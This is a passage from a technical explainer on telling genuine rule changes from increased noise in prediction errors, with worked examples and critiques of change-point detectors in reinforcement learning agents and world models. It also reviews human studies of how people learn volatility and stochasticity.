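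## Using the pattern of errors over time to tell more noise from a new rule

An alarm based only on the size of the errors, or on a variance learned from them, goes off both when a clock has jumped and when its readings have become noisier. After a jump, the agent should learn the new time, but when the noise has increased, it only needs to increase its predicted variance.

An agent might see ten standardized errors of +2, or ten that alternate between +2 and −2. The squares add up to 40 in both cases. If the old rule still held and the noise were Gaussian, the sum of squares would average 10 and reach 40 in only about one in 60,000 stretches of ten readings, so something has very probably changed. The agent can add the errors with their signs to help find out what. Under the old rule, this signed sum divided by √10 has a standard deviation of 1. It is 6.3 for the constant errors and 0 for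 the alternating ones. Errors that all have the same sign suggest that the mean has moved, while large errors that cancel suggest more noise.

The signed sum still depends on the noise level. If the noise's standard deviation doubles, the signed sum's does too, and 13% of stretches then pass a threshold of ±3. Dividing the sum by the spread of the recent errors around their own average, as in a t-test, corrects for this. A lasting shift moves the average along with the errors, so it doesn't inflate the spread.

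### When a new rule produces errors of both signs

A new rule doesn't always push the errors in one direction. Suppose the agent turns a knob left or right at random on every step, and the clock's hand moves accordingly. Then the knob's gearing changes, and each turn moves the hand three predicted deviations further than before. The errors are positive after a right turn and negative after a left turn. In the table, a right turn counts as +1 and a left turn as −1:

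| What changed | Average z | Average z² | Average product of successive errors | Average of z × action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clock jumped by 3 deviations | 3 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| The noise variance rose tenfold | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The knob's gearing changed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

Without the last column, the new gearing looks exactly like noise. So when errors have mixed signs, the agent has to check whether they depend on its inputs and actions before attributing them to noise.

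Testing many inputs creates false matches. An irrelevant on-off input has a 2 in 1,024 chance of matching the signs of all ten errors, in one direction or the other. With 1,000 such inputs, the chance that at least one matches is about 86%. A safer method is to train a small second model to predict the errors from the inputs and actions, then test it on later errors. If it predicts them well, the agent has found a new rule. If it doesn't, the errors may still follow a rule that depends on something the agent can't observe, such as the lamp beside the clock in the earlier example.

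### A drifting value and a noisy reading

Successive errors carry information even when no input explains them. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, use a model in which a hidden value drifts a little on every step and the learner sees it only through noisy readings:

hidden value: xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

reading: oₜ = xₜ + uₜ

The drift eₜ has variance v, which they call volatility, and the observation noise uₜ has variance s, which they call stochasticity. Volatility is change in the thing being predicted, and stochasticity is noise in the sense used so far. Both make the readings harder to predict, but they leave different traces. The difference between two successive readings is:

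oₜ − oₜ₋₁ = eₜ + uₜ − uₜ₋₁

The three terms are independent, so the difference has variance v + 2s. The next difference is eₜ₊₁ + uₜ₊₁ − uₜ. The two share only uₜ, which is added in the first and subtracted in the second, so their covariance is −s. A reading that is too high by chance produces a rise and then a fall, while a real increase in the hidden value produces only the rise.

Solving for the two unknowns gives:

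s = −covariance

v = variance + 2 × covariance

Here are two streams whose differences have the same variance, 10:

| Stream | Covariance of successive differences | s | v | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly noise | −4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Mostly drift | −0.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.95 |

The last column comes from the Kalman filter, the best possible learner for this model when v and s are known. It moves its estimate by a fraction α of each prediction error:

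α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here w is the variance of the learner's belief about the hidden value, which measures how uncertain the learner is. The table gives the value α settles at. In the drifting stream, the learner should replace its old estimate almost entirely with each new reading. In the noisy stream, it should move only about a third of the way toward each new reading, although the readings jump around just as much.

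Estimating the covariance takes many differences. After ten, its standard error is about 4 in the noisy stream and 3 in the drifting one, roughly as large as the gap between the true values. After 100, the standard error is close to 1 in both. Short samples can give a positive covariance, which would imply a negative s, so a practical estimator has to keep both variances from going below zero.

### Estimating drift and noise together

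Piray and Daw's estimator treats v and s as unknown and allows both to change over time. Exact inference is intractable in this model, so they use a particle filter, which tracks about 100 guesses, each a pair of values for v and s. Every guess runs its own Kalman filter. After each reading, the estimator does the following:

1. It lets every guess change slightly.
2. It reweights each guess by the probability that its filter gave to the reading, using a Gaussian with variance w + v + s.
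3. It updates every filter, and averages their estimates and learning rates by weight. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, it redraws the set in proportion to the weights.

The probability of one reading depends only on the total w + v + s, so a single error does little to distinguish drift from noise. The difference emerges over many readings, through the filters' estimates. If a guess has too much drift, its filter overreacts to chance fluctuations and then misses in the opposite direction. With too little drift, the estimate lags behind and keeps missing on the same side. Both make the errors larger than necessary, so the guess loses weight.

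Piray and Daw ran the model 10,000 times in simulations that combined a volatility of 0.5 or 1.5 with a stochasticity of 1 or 3. The model's estimates tracked the true values in all four combinations. The learning rate rose with volatility and fell with stochasticity, as it should.

Holding either stochasticity or volatility fixed made the model's learning rate move in the wrong direction. With stochasticity fixed, the model treated extra noise as drift and learned faster instead of slower. With volatility fixed, it made the opposite error, treating extra drift as noise and learning more slowly.

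The two streams above show why. A learner that assumes s = 0.5 and looks only at the variance of the differences would infer that v = 10 − 2 × 0.5 = 9, and in the noisy stream it would use a learning rate of 0.95 instead of 0.37. A learner that assumes v = 1 would infer that s = 4.5, and in the drifting stream it would use 0.37 instead of 0.95. Similarly, a detector with a fixed noise level mistakes added noise for a change of rule, and one that can only widen its noise estimate treats a real change as noise.

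The model also explains two findings from animal learning that seem to conflict. Hall and Pearce trained rats to expect a moderate shock after a tone and later made the shock stronger. Rats that had experienced a few tones without a shock just before the increase learned about it faster. But after training in which a cue leads to a reward on only half the trials, animals are slower to learn that the rewards have stopped. The model treats a few surprises after a long stable period as a sign of volatility, and surprises spread evenly through training as a sign of stochasticity.

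Piray and Daw point to older experiments on rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala, which show a reversal like the one in their simulations. A change in the training schedule made healthy rats learn faster afterwards, but made rats with the damage learn more slowly. The model reproduces this result when they treat the damage as fixing volatility at a low value. That assumption is their interpretation of existing results, and they acknowledge that many of the findings they cover could have other explanations.

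The hidden value in this model drifts, whereas a clock that jumps changes all at once. Piray and Daw expect their main points to hold for sudden changes too. In simulations with occasional jumps, the model's learning rate rose after each jump.

### Can people tell the difference?

In a later study, *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, Piray and Daw (2024) asked 223 people to catch bags of coins dropped by an invisible bird. The bird's movement created volatility, with a variance of 4 or 49, and the wind created stochasticity, with a variance of 16 or 64. Each participant played all four combinations without being told the values. The formula above gives ideal learning rates from 0.22 (a steady bird in a strong wind) to 0.79 (an erratic bird in a light wind).

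On average, participants learned faster when volatility was high and more slowly when stochasticity was high. Their learning rates were generally above the ideal, especially when the bird was steady. Almost 30% responded to stochasticity in the wrong direction, and 35% did so for volatility.

Piray and Daw also looked for signs that people use the pattern of their errors. When two successive errors had the same sign, the learning rate rose by about 0.03 on average on the next trial, and when the signs differed, it fell by about as much. Random variation in the learning rate might produce some of this, because someone who happens to overcorrect will tend to miss on the other side, and their next correction will probably be closer to normal. But none of the paper's alternative models reproduced the pattern, including one with randomly varying updates.

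Pulcu and Browning (2025) got a less favourable result in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*. Their 70 participants chose between two shapes, each of which brought both a gain and a loss, over six blocks of 60 trials. Blocks with high volatility and low noise covered a similar range of outcomes to blocks with low volatility and high noise, so they couldn't be told apart by the size of the outcomes. Participants' learning rates rose with volatility but didn't respond consistently to noise. When volatility was low, more noise made participants learn faster.

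An ideal Bayesian learner given the same outcomes adjusted correctly to both noise and volatility. Removing its ability to track changes in either one produced the same reversals as in Piray and Daw's simulations, but neither impaired version matched the participants. A learner that represented both quantities only coarsely matched them better. Pulcu and Browning conclude that people try to estimate noise, but imprecisely enough to mistake some of it for volatility. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because their tasks differ in many ways. For example, Piray and Daw told their participants that the bird and the wind were separate sources of variation, which may have helped them tell noise from volatility.

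Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, repeated the bird task with 2,532 people. The average effects were the same as before, and much clearer statistically. They then sorted participants using the average effects in an earlier sample of 643 people as thresholds:

| Group | Number | Response to volatility | Response to stochasticity |
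|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 526 | learns faster | learns more slowly |
| Stochasticity-blind | 349 | learns faster | learns faster |
| Volatility-blind | 315 | learns more slowly | learns more slowly |

The other 1,342 participants met none of the definitions. The two blind groups show reversals because Fang and Piray selected people who showed them. The groups may not be distinct types of learner, because effects that varied continuously from person to person would produce the same groups.

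In a second experiment, 723 people predicted which of two sides of a beach a hidden animal was on. The animal switched sides with probability v (volatility), and waves made the outcome misleading with probability s (stochasticity). Participants looked for treasure in one version and avoided jellyfish in the other. Each version had four blocks of 40 trials. In both, learning rates again rose with volatility and fell with stochasticity. This evidence is weaker than that from the bird task, because Fang and Piray couldn't measure learning rates directly from two-way choices and instead derived them from a fitted model that itself estimates v and s together.

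With two possible outcomes, drift and noise can make neighbouring observations match equally often, so telling them apart requires comparing observations further apart. If the animal switches on 10% of trials and the waves never mislead, the outcome repeats on 90% of trials. The same is true if the animal never moves and the waves mislead about 5.3% of the time. Two trials apart, outcomes still match 90% of the time in the noisy case but only 82% in the switching case, because switches add up over time and misleading outcomes don't.

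### Weighing a new segment against wider noise

The standard tool for sudden changes is Bayesian online change-point detection, which Adams and MacKay introduced in 2007. It divides the past into segments, each with its own rule, and tracks the probability of every possible starting time for the current segment. For each starting time, it predicts the next reading using only the data since then. It then multiplies the probability of that starting time by the density its prediction gave to the actual reading, and moves a small share of the total probability, the hazard rate, to a new segment that uses no earlier data.

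If the noise variance is unknown, the model has to estimate it separately for each segment. The prediction is then a Student-t distribution, which has heavy tails when the segment has little data and approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate. A run of large errors could therefore mean that a new segment has begun or that the current one is noisier than it seemed. The first explanation is weighted by the hazard rate, the prior probability that a new segment begins at a given step. The second becomes less probable the longer the segment has been quiet, because one variance has to fit all of its readings.

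The ten errors from the start of this section show how the comparison works. Suppose the old segment has 100 readings' worth of evidence for a variance of 1, and a change of mean and a change of noise each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 per step. A new mean could plausibly lie about five deviations away on either side. After a change of noise, the new variance is known only as well as four readings would determine it. The table gives the logarithm of each explanation's probability density, assuming that any change came just before the first error shown:

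| Explanation | Ten errors of +2 | Ten alternating errors | Twenty alternating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same segment, noise re-estimated | −27.5 | −27.5 | −52.8 |
| New mean, same noise | −18.9 | −38.9 | −68.4 |
| Same mean, new noise | −29.8 | −29.8 | −51.3 |

Ten errors of +2 favour a new mean over the old segment by about 5,000 to 1. Ten alternating errors still favour the old segment over a new noise level by about 10 to 1, but 20 favour the new noise level by about 5 to 1. A new mean is never a plausible explanation for the alternating errors.

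The usual version of the method gives each new segment a new mean and a new variance, so it reports a change point whether the mean or the variance changed. To find out what changed, the agent has to compare the estimates from before and after the change point, or treat the two kinds of change as separate explanations, as in the table.

The prior on the variance matters most in close cases. Three errors of +4 in a row could mean that a new segment has started or that the old one was noisier than it seemed. With 100 readings' worth of evidence for the old variance, the odds are almost 50,000 to 1 in favour of a new mean. With ten readings' worth, they fall to 7 to 1, and with four they become almost 2 to 1 in favour of the old segment. In that last case, a fourth error of +4 would change the odds to about 4 to 1 in favour of a new mean.

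The evidence consists of the prior's strength plus the readings in the current segment, so the choice of prior has the most influence soon after a change. But if the designer makes the detector forget old errors quickly, the evidence never builds up, and wider noise can still easily account for any error.

Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines adapted the method to agents in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023). A Markov decision process is an environment in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. Their detector treats the next state as the roll of a die with one face per state. It restarts when a later starting time becomes more probable than the current one, and drops the data from before the restart. They prove near-optimal guarantees on false alarms and detection delay.

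A die has no noise level separate from its probabilities, so any change in them counts as a change of rule. If a door that opens on 90% of attempts starts to open on only 10%, it is as predictable as before but follows a new rule. If it starts to open on 50% instead, it has become noisier. The detector can flag both changes, and the agent can tell them apart by comparing the entropy of the outcomes before and after. Entropy stays at 0.33 nats in the first case and rises to 0.69 nats in the second.

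### When the noise itself changes

An alarm that responds only to high scores misses a fall in the noise, as when the broken television showed plain grey. Smaller errors look harmless, but missing the fall means that later errors are scored as less unusual than they are. If the clock's standard deviation drops from 0.1 to 0.05 and the model keeps predicting 0.1, a later jump of 0.2 is four times the true standard deviation but has a z of only 2.

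A two-sided test can detect either a rise or a fall in noise. If the noise is Gaussian and unchanged, the sum of z² over 20 readings averages 20, with a 0.1% chance of falling below 5.9 and a 0.1% chance of exceeding 45.3. The sum exceeds the upper limit 94% of the time if the standard deviation doubles, but falls below the lower limit only 74% of the time if it halves.

The same asymmetry appears when the agent accumulates evidence with CUSUM. These are the log-likelihood ratios for each reading:

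- standard deviation doubled: 0.375z² − 0.69
- standard deviation halved: 0.69 − 1.5z²

At the earlier threshold of 9.21, the delay formula gives about 11 readings for a doubling of the noise's standard deviation and 29 for a halving. A single large error can add a lot of evidence for wider noise, but even an error of zero adds only 0.69 for narrower noise. An alarm for a halving therefore needs at least 14 readings.

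A jump in the mean also increases z², so a test for noise should measure each error from the recent average or use the differences between successive readings. A rise in volatility also makes those differences larger, but the covariance between successive differences shows whether the extra variance comes from noise or from drift.

The agent still needs the signed test, because a shift in the average raises z² and a fall in noise lowers it, so the two can cancel. This happened with the television whose average reading rose while its static shrank. The signed test detects that shift, since after 20 of those readings the signed sum divided by √20 is about 4.4.

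## Change detectors built into reinforcement learning agents

Several groups have built change detectors into reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn rewards. All the designs below predict more than one possible next observation, but only one scales its prediction errors by the predicted variance.

### Evidence for a context the agent has never met

Model-based context detection (MBCD), by Alegre and colleagues, is designed for an environment that switches without warning between several sets of rules, called contexts. The agent keeps a separate model of each context it has identified and a policy (a way of choosing actions) trained for that context.

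Each model is an ensemble of five networks. Every network takes the current state and action and predicts a mean and a variance for each feature of the next state and for the reward. MBCD combines the five predictions into one Gaussian with the total variance described earlier. Because the model also predicts the reward, the agent can detect a change in its goal as well as in its surroundings.

The agent runs a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test for each known context. At each step, it divides the observation's density under that context's model by its density under the current model, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to the context's sum. If a sum passes the threshold, the agent switches to that context's model and policy.

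A context that the agent has never met has no model, so MBCD uses a stand-in. It takes the current model's Gaussian, keeps the variances, and moves the centre to a point δ standard deviations away from the observation that has just arrived, in every feature. Here δ is the smallest shift the designer wants to detect. For d features, and leaving out terms that both densities share, the log densities are:

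log density under the current model = −½ × (sum of z²)

log density under the stand-in = −½ × dδ²

The evidence for a new context is the difference:

evidence = ½ × (sum of z² − dδ²)

If nothing has changed and the model is calibrated, the sum of z² averages d, so the evidence averages ½d(1 − δ²). This is negative only if δ is greater than 1. At δ = 1, the evidence is the plain excess NLL, which often raises false alarms. A larger δ subtracts an allowance of ½(δ² − 1) per feature.

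In the paper's prose, the stand-in's centre moves by δ standard deviations, but in its formula the centre moves by δ times the variance. Using the formula would replace dδ² with δ² times the sum of the variances, which depends on the units. With δ = 2, the evidence from the undisturbed clock would then rise by an average of 0.48 per step, while the television's evidence would rise only if its average z² exceeded 400. Anyone implementing the method should use the version in the prose.

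In the main experiments, δ was 2 and the threshold was 100. The agent controlled Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose state has 17 features, so d is 18 with the reward. Without a change, the evidence should average −27 per step. It starts to climb only if the average z² exceeds 4, which requires these shifts:

| Features that shift | Smallest shift that makes the evidence climb |
|---|---|
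| All 18 | 1.7 predicted deviations |
| 9 | 2.4 predicted deviations |
| 1 | 7.3 predicted deviations |

A large fault in a single sensor can therefore go unnoticed. The stand-in subtracts δ² for every feature, including those that have not changed, so extra features make a small fault harder to find. Alegre and colleagues cite a proof by Healy that the delay of a multivariate CUSUM does not depend on the number of features, but that result is for a shift whose size and direction are known in advance.

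In return, the detector tolerates poor calibration. In an unchanged environment, its evidence drifts upwards only if the predicted deviations are less than half the right size. A 10% error, which ruined the plain sum of excess NLL, would hardly matter here.

The threshold of 100 would limit false alarms to about one in 10⁴³ steps if the evidence were a true log-likelihood ratio. The evidence is not a true ratio because a Gaussian whose mean follows the observation gives every possible observation the same density, and those densities cannot add up to 1. The difference is small at δ = 2, where the earlier equation for the growth of false alarms gives θ = 0.98, compared with 1 for a true ratio. At δ = 1.1, θ would be about 0.33, and the threshold would have to be three times as high for the same false-alarm rate.

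MBCD also has a warm-up period. It computes no detection statistics in a new context until the ensemble's disagreement has fallen, because a model that has barely started learning makes large errors even when the environment hasn't changed. If the environment changes again during the warm-up, MBCD can't detect it, and data from before and after the change train the same model. MBCD therefore has to assume that the environment stays stable during this period. Alegre and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since no method could handle an environment that changes fast enough.

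### What happened to Half-Cheetah

The robot had to run at a target speed. Alegre and colleagues changed that speed, disabled a joint, reversed a joint's motor, or added a headwind. They report that the statistics crossed the threshold only a few steps after a change, which is consistent with the formula. If all 18 features shift by two standard deviations, the evidence climbs by 9 per step and reaches 100 in about 11 steps. If they shift by three, it reaches 100 in about two steps.

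MBCD did no better than a similar agent with a single model the first time each context appeared, because both had to learn it. When a context returned, MBCD reused the old model and policy and performed almost optimally, while the single-model agent did worse because it had averaged over different rules. In another test, the context changed every 25 steps after an initial training period. MBCD's total reward stayed close to that of an agent that already had the best policy for each context and learned of every change immediately.

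These results show that fast detection can help an agent earn more reward. They provide less evidence about whether it can tell change from noise, because Half-Cheetah's physics are deterministic and the experiments included nothing like a noisy television. The paper reports rewards and plots of the statistics, but not the rates of false alarms or missed changes.

MBCD did not treat the wind as a new context and used the default model both with and without it. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind did not significantly change how the robot's state evolved, and that one policy could handle both conditions without losing much reward in the long run.

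The reward alone cannot confirm this explanation, because a policy may still perform well in a wind that clearly changes the robot's movements. Another possibility is that the model learned to predict the wind's effects. MBCD keeps training each context's model on all the data stored for that context, so if the wind raises no alarm, the model trains on windy and calm data together.

Suppose the wind shifted every feature by 1.5 predicted standard deviations. The evidence would fall by about 6.8 per step, so the alarm would never go off, even with a frozen model. Once the store held equal amounts of windy and calm data, the best-fitting single Gaussian would have a standard deviation 25% larger than before.

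The detector would probably catch a larger shift before the model absorbed it. The model updates only every 250 steps, and any change that raises the evidence by more than 0.4 per step reaches the threshold within that time. So if the model did absorb the change, it probably did so after the detector missed it because of the large δ. Comparing the default model's predicted variance on calm data before and after the windy period would help settle this, but the paper does not report it.

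Colombo (2022), in a thesis on a version of MBCD for environments that drift, describes a related problem in which samples stored before the drift can harm the model because they follow a different rule. The longer the environment was stable beforehand, the more these samples outnumber the new ones, so what the model learns depends on how long each context lasted.

MBCD has this problem only when its detector misses a change. When it detects one, it stops training the old context's model and starts a new model with an empty data store, so the old model stays fixed as a reference until the agent returns to that context.

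### Distances that grow with the noise

An agent can also predict a whole distribution and then ignore its width when scoring prediction errors. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) uses recurrent implicit quantile networks (RIQNs), which learn the shape of the noise without assuming it is Gaussian. "Recurrent" means that the network keeps a memory of earlier observations. The network takes a random number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9, and outputs the value that the next observation should stay below with that probability. Feeding in many random numbers produces samples from the predicted distribution.

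Danesh and Fern trained an ensemble of five such models and drew eight samples from each. Their anomaly score is the average absolute distance from the 40 samples to the actual observation. They do not subtract the distance that noise alone would produce.

That distance can be large even when the prediction is right, because the sample and the observation are then two independent draws from the same distribution. For Gaussian noise, their average distance is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so the undisturbed clock scores 0.11 on average and the television 11.3. The clock still scores only 0.5 after its jump of 0.5. The score therefore has the same fault as raw squared error, even though the network has learned exactly how noisy each source is.

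The samples already contain the information needed to correct this. Under unchanged conditions, the samples should be about as far from each other as they are from the observation, so the agent can divide the second distance by the first:

| Source | Samples to observation | Samples to each other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock before the jump | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Clock after the jump | 0.50 | 0.11 | 4.4 |
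| Television | 11.3 | 11.3 | 1 |

With enough samples, an alarm at a ratio of 2.66 would match the ±3 rule for Gaussian noise. Drawing the samples from all five models would also increase the denominator where the models disagree, which would account for the models' uncertainty from limited knowledge.

Danesh and Fern tried other scores, but in an initial investigation they found none that was significantly better. This may be because they used simulated physics tasks with little inherent noise, where correcting for unequal noise cannot help much.

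The benchmark covered seven such tasks, with four kinds of sensor fault and four kinds of change to the physics. One measure was the AUC, the chance that a step after the change scores higher than a step before it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The RIQNs' AUC was between 0.78 and 0.87 for changes to the physics. Networks that predicted a single value did worse on every task, which suggests that modelling the noise helped even without a correction. Using five models instead of one raised the average AUC on Acrobot from 0.82 to 0.89.

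The alarms were less successful. Danesh and Fern passed the scores to a CUSUM with the same settings for every task, which raised false alarms on roughly 10% of ordinary steps. They say this rate is too high for practical use and needs to fall by orders of magnitude.

So many false alarms also make the short delays hard to interpret. On the CartPole task, where the agent balances a pole, the alarm went off on 17% of ordinary steps in the tests of sensor faults. A detector that went off at random that often would take about six steps to raise an alarm, and the RIQNs took 5.1. The evidence is better for a four-legged robot with altered physics, where the false-alarm rate was 7%. A random detector with that rate would take about 14 steps, and the RIQNs took 2.6. If false alarms come in clusters, a random detector would take longer than these estimates.

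*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton et al., 2025) used the RIQNs as a baseline and had to tune the CUSUM separately for each environment. The threshold ranged from 0.0000001 in the Atari game Freeway to 0.1 on simulated robots. Some of this range presumably reflects different kinds of observation, but it also shows that a threshold in raw units transfers poorly between environments. Even after tuning, the false-positive rate averaged 31% on Atari games and 28% on the robots.

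*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a more recent comparison, shows that an unscaled score can rank steps well and still work poorly as an alarm. It tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. One detector uses an ensemble of networks that predict a mean and a variance for the next state. It draws samples from each network's Gaussian, and its score is the squared distance from the actual state to the nearest sample. The variance determines how widely the samples spread, but the score still grows with the noise.

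This detector had the highest average AUC of the eight, at 0.874, when Mittag and colleagues compared altered flights with normal flights at the same time step. It was also the slowest to raise an alarm, taking 272 steps on average out of a possible 334. In one test, every change in the spacecraft's state was 2.2 times its normal size, and the alarm still took 297 steps.

The immediate cause was the threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score on held-out normal flights. Many scores after a change were higher than normal for that moment but below this maximum. This would happen if some parts of a flight were harder to predict than others. If touchdown is hard to predict, for instance, errors there could set a threshold far too high for smooth flight. In normal flights, the detector's scores did tend to be higher at late steps than at early ones.

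None of the eight detectors divides by the predicted variance for each prediction, though doing so might have helped. The CUSUM detector accumulated deviations from a fixed average and had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing. This result does not show how a CUSUM of standardized errors would perform. All the results come from one game and one trained agent, with 20 altered flights for each of nine anomalies.

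Ensemble disagreement had an AUC of 0.720, probably because some changes took the spacecraft into situations the agent had rarely met. The hardest change to detect altered the spacecraft's movement only when it fired its main engine. The best detector had an AUC of only 0.636 on this change and never raised an alarm.

### Surprise inside a world model

Agents that take camera images as input often predict a compressed code for the next image instead of its pixels. Zollicoffer and colleagues built their detector on DreamerV2, a world model of this kind. DreamerV2 summarizes past observations and actions in a history h and represents the current image x by a code z. It predicts z twice, first from h alone, before the image arrives, and then from both h and x. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two predictions, so in a predictable environment the image should add little information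 beyond the history.

The detector also computes both predictions with an empty history, h₀. It treats the environment as unchanged as long as this inequality holds:

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

The left side measures how much the image changed the prediction made from the history. The right side measures how much closer the model gets to the full prediction from the image alone than from an empty history. The detector raises an alarm when the left side is larger. It has no threshold to set, which the researchers consider essential because tuning one requires some idea of what changes to expect.

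When the image alone identifies the code, the last term of the rule is zero. The alarm then goes off if the agent would have predicted the code better without the history, that is, if the history gave the code a lower probability than the empty history did. This is a likelihood ratio between two predictions of the same code, so a surprising image does not raise an alarm if it would have been even more surprising without the history.

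Suppose there are 1,000 possible codes and the empty history makes them all equally likely. The right side is then always ln 1,000, or 6.9. For the clock, suppose the history gives 99% of the probability to the expected code and divides the rest equally among the others:

| What the agent sees | Left side | Right side | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock showing the expected time | 0.01 | 6.9 | no |
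| Clock after a jump | 11.5 | 6.9 | yes |
| Television with 10 equally likely images | 2.3 | 6.9 | no |
| Television with 1,000 equally likely images | 6.9 | 6.9 | borderline |

The rule works well for the first television, because knowing that the television is in view narrows the possibilities from 1,000 codes to 10. For the second, the history doesn't help, so the two sides are equal and small errors in the network determine whether the alarm goes off. If the network identified the code slightly less well from the image alone than from the image and its history, with a divergence of 0.1, the right side would fall to 6.8 and the alarm would go off on every step.

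A real television usually fills only part of the view, and the predictable parts of the image keep the right side above the left, which protects against false alarms. The world model might also learn to leave static out of its code, because unpredictable codes increase the training loss. Static would then add nothing to either side, but the detector could miss a change in the static itself.

In practice, the gap between the two sides of the inequality depends on what the network predicts from an empty history, which need not resemble the even spread in this example. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality is an approximation. They derive a guarantee only for a perfectly trained model and add a condition on how informative the image is. They also warn that the properties of KL divergence could cause the inequality to be violated even when nothing has changed.

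### False alarms and delays in the world-model experiments

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the rule in MiniGrid mazes, on four Atari games, and on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite that the agent saw as images. They trained each agent in the ordinary environment and then changed it, for example by making cars invisible or stiffening a robot's joints. Their rule had a false-positive rate of at most 1% in every environment, compared with 52% for the RIQNs in the maze.

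They also tested a simpler method, which compares the image predicted before the observation with the one reconstructed afterwards and needs a tuned threshold. These are some of the average delays, in steps:

| Change | Latent inequality | Image comparison | RIQNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | at most 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 |
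| SeaQuest: gravity gets stronger | 45.8 | 24.1 | 157.3 |
| Balancing a pole: pole becomes heavier | 51.9 | 45.4 | 6.2 |
| Four-legged robot: joints much stiffer | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 |

The latent inequality detected seven of the 12 changes to Atari games almost at once, mostly those that obviously altered the picture. It was slower when objects looked the same but moved differently. The form of the rule may partly explain this, because a robot with stiffer joints moves differently from the prediction, but its next image still looks much more like that prediction than like a prediction made from an empty history.

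SeaQuest fits this explanation fairly well. The left side of the inequality distinguished steps before and after the change with an AUC of 0.949, yet the alarm took 46 steps to go off. Gravity also strengthened gradually, which probably accounts for part of the delay. For the stiff-jointed robot, the AUC was only 0.507, so the world model had barely responded to the change and no threshold would have helped.

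The RIQNs' quick response to the heavier pole is weak evidence in their favour, because their false-positive rate on that task was 68%, and an alarm going off at random that often would also respond within about two steps.

The latent inequality's low false-positive rate is more impressive, especially since Zollicoffer and colleagues developed the rule before choosing the Atari and robot tests. But if the rate is per step, "at most 1%" could still mean one false alarm every 100 steps, and the designer can't easily reduce it because the rule has no threshold to adjust. Adding up the difference between the inequality's two sides over several steps might help, but the detector tests each step separately.

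These experiments also don't test the noisy-TV problem, because noise appears only as a change, when random pixels suddenly cover the robot's view. The rule detected strong noise within four steps on all four robots, which is correct because the environment had changed. None of the ordinary environments is described as containing a television that showed static throughout training. The false-positive rates therefore can't show whether the rule raises false alarms when static is normal.

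The rule also doesn't account separately for what the agent hasn't yet learned. In a maze with a door, the agent had always started on the left and never needed to look back at the door from the right. When it later started on the right, the detector treated the unfamiliar view as a change, although that view had always been possible. In a test where the real change was a goal that no longer worked, the detector's accuracy was 49%. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised accuracy to 91%, but an agent seldom sees every view in advance.

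### What current world models learn about noise

MBCD and the ensemble in the LunarLander comparison learn a variance for each feature, but they predict short lists of positions and speeds, not images. DreamerV2's image decoder predicts only the average brightness of each pixel and assumes a fixed variance, so its pixel errors cannot be scaled by a learned variance. DreamerV2 does learn how unpredictable the next code is, because it uses the history to assign a probability to every possible code.

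That is enough to calculate an excess NLL. If the image identifies the code, the left side of the inequality is the NLL of that code, and the agent can subtract the entropy of its prediction from the history. In the example with 1,000 codes, both televisions would score exactly 0, the undisturbed clock about −0.1 and the shifted clock 11.4. The borderline case disappears because the agent compares the surprise with the surprise it expected given the history, instead of with a prediction made from an empty history. This score would need a threshold, and it would work only if the code probabilities were calibrated.

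Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried two other kinds of world model on Freeway. IRIS, which uses a transformer, predicts probabilities for discrete codes, so the same subtraction should be possible. Their rule was slower with IRIS than with DreamerV2, with average delays of 3 to 13 steps. They attribute this to situations the model had seen too rarely. Diamond, a diffusion model, generates the next image directly and has no code to compare, so they used the image comparison instead. A model like Diamond could estimate the noise by generating several possible next images and measuring the distances between them, as in the correction for the RIQNs, but this would multiply the computation at every step.

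The robot in *AWARE*, described earlier, shows that some systems do standardize their errors directly.

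## Testing whether a detector separates noise from change

Most agents in these experiments faced changes in environments with little noise. Testing whether a detector can tell noise from change requires both in the same environment, in every combination.

### Seven cases

A small simulation is enough to test a detector. At every step the agent reads a clock, a screen and a power light. The screen shows static only when the light is on; otherwise the screen is grey and its reading varies by only 0.1. The clock and the static have the same standard deviations as before (0.1 and 10). The first four cases cover every combination of the television being on or off and the clock jumping or not, and the other three are harder.

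| Case | Correct response | Fault behind a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Television off, nothing changes | Alarms only at the permitted rate | The threshold is too low or the predicted deviation too small |
| Television on, nothing changes | No more alarms than with it off | The detector mistakes noise for change |
| Television off, clock jumps by 0.5 | An alarm within a step or two | The predicted deviation is too large or the threshold too high |
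| Television on, clock jumps by 0.5 | An alarm just as soon | The static drowns out the change |
| The static's average shifts by 50 | An alarm within a step or two | The detector ignores anything noisy |
| The clock's standard deviation doubles or halves | An alarm, ideally labelled as a change in noise | Silence means that the detector checks only averages or that the variance has absorbed the change |
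| The agent enters a room that it never saw in training | No alarm | The detector mistakes ignorance for change |

The television must be on in about half of the training episodes. Otherwise its static is new to the model, and an alarm about it is correct.

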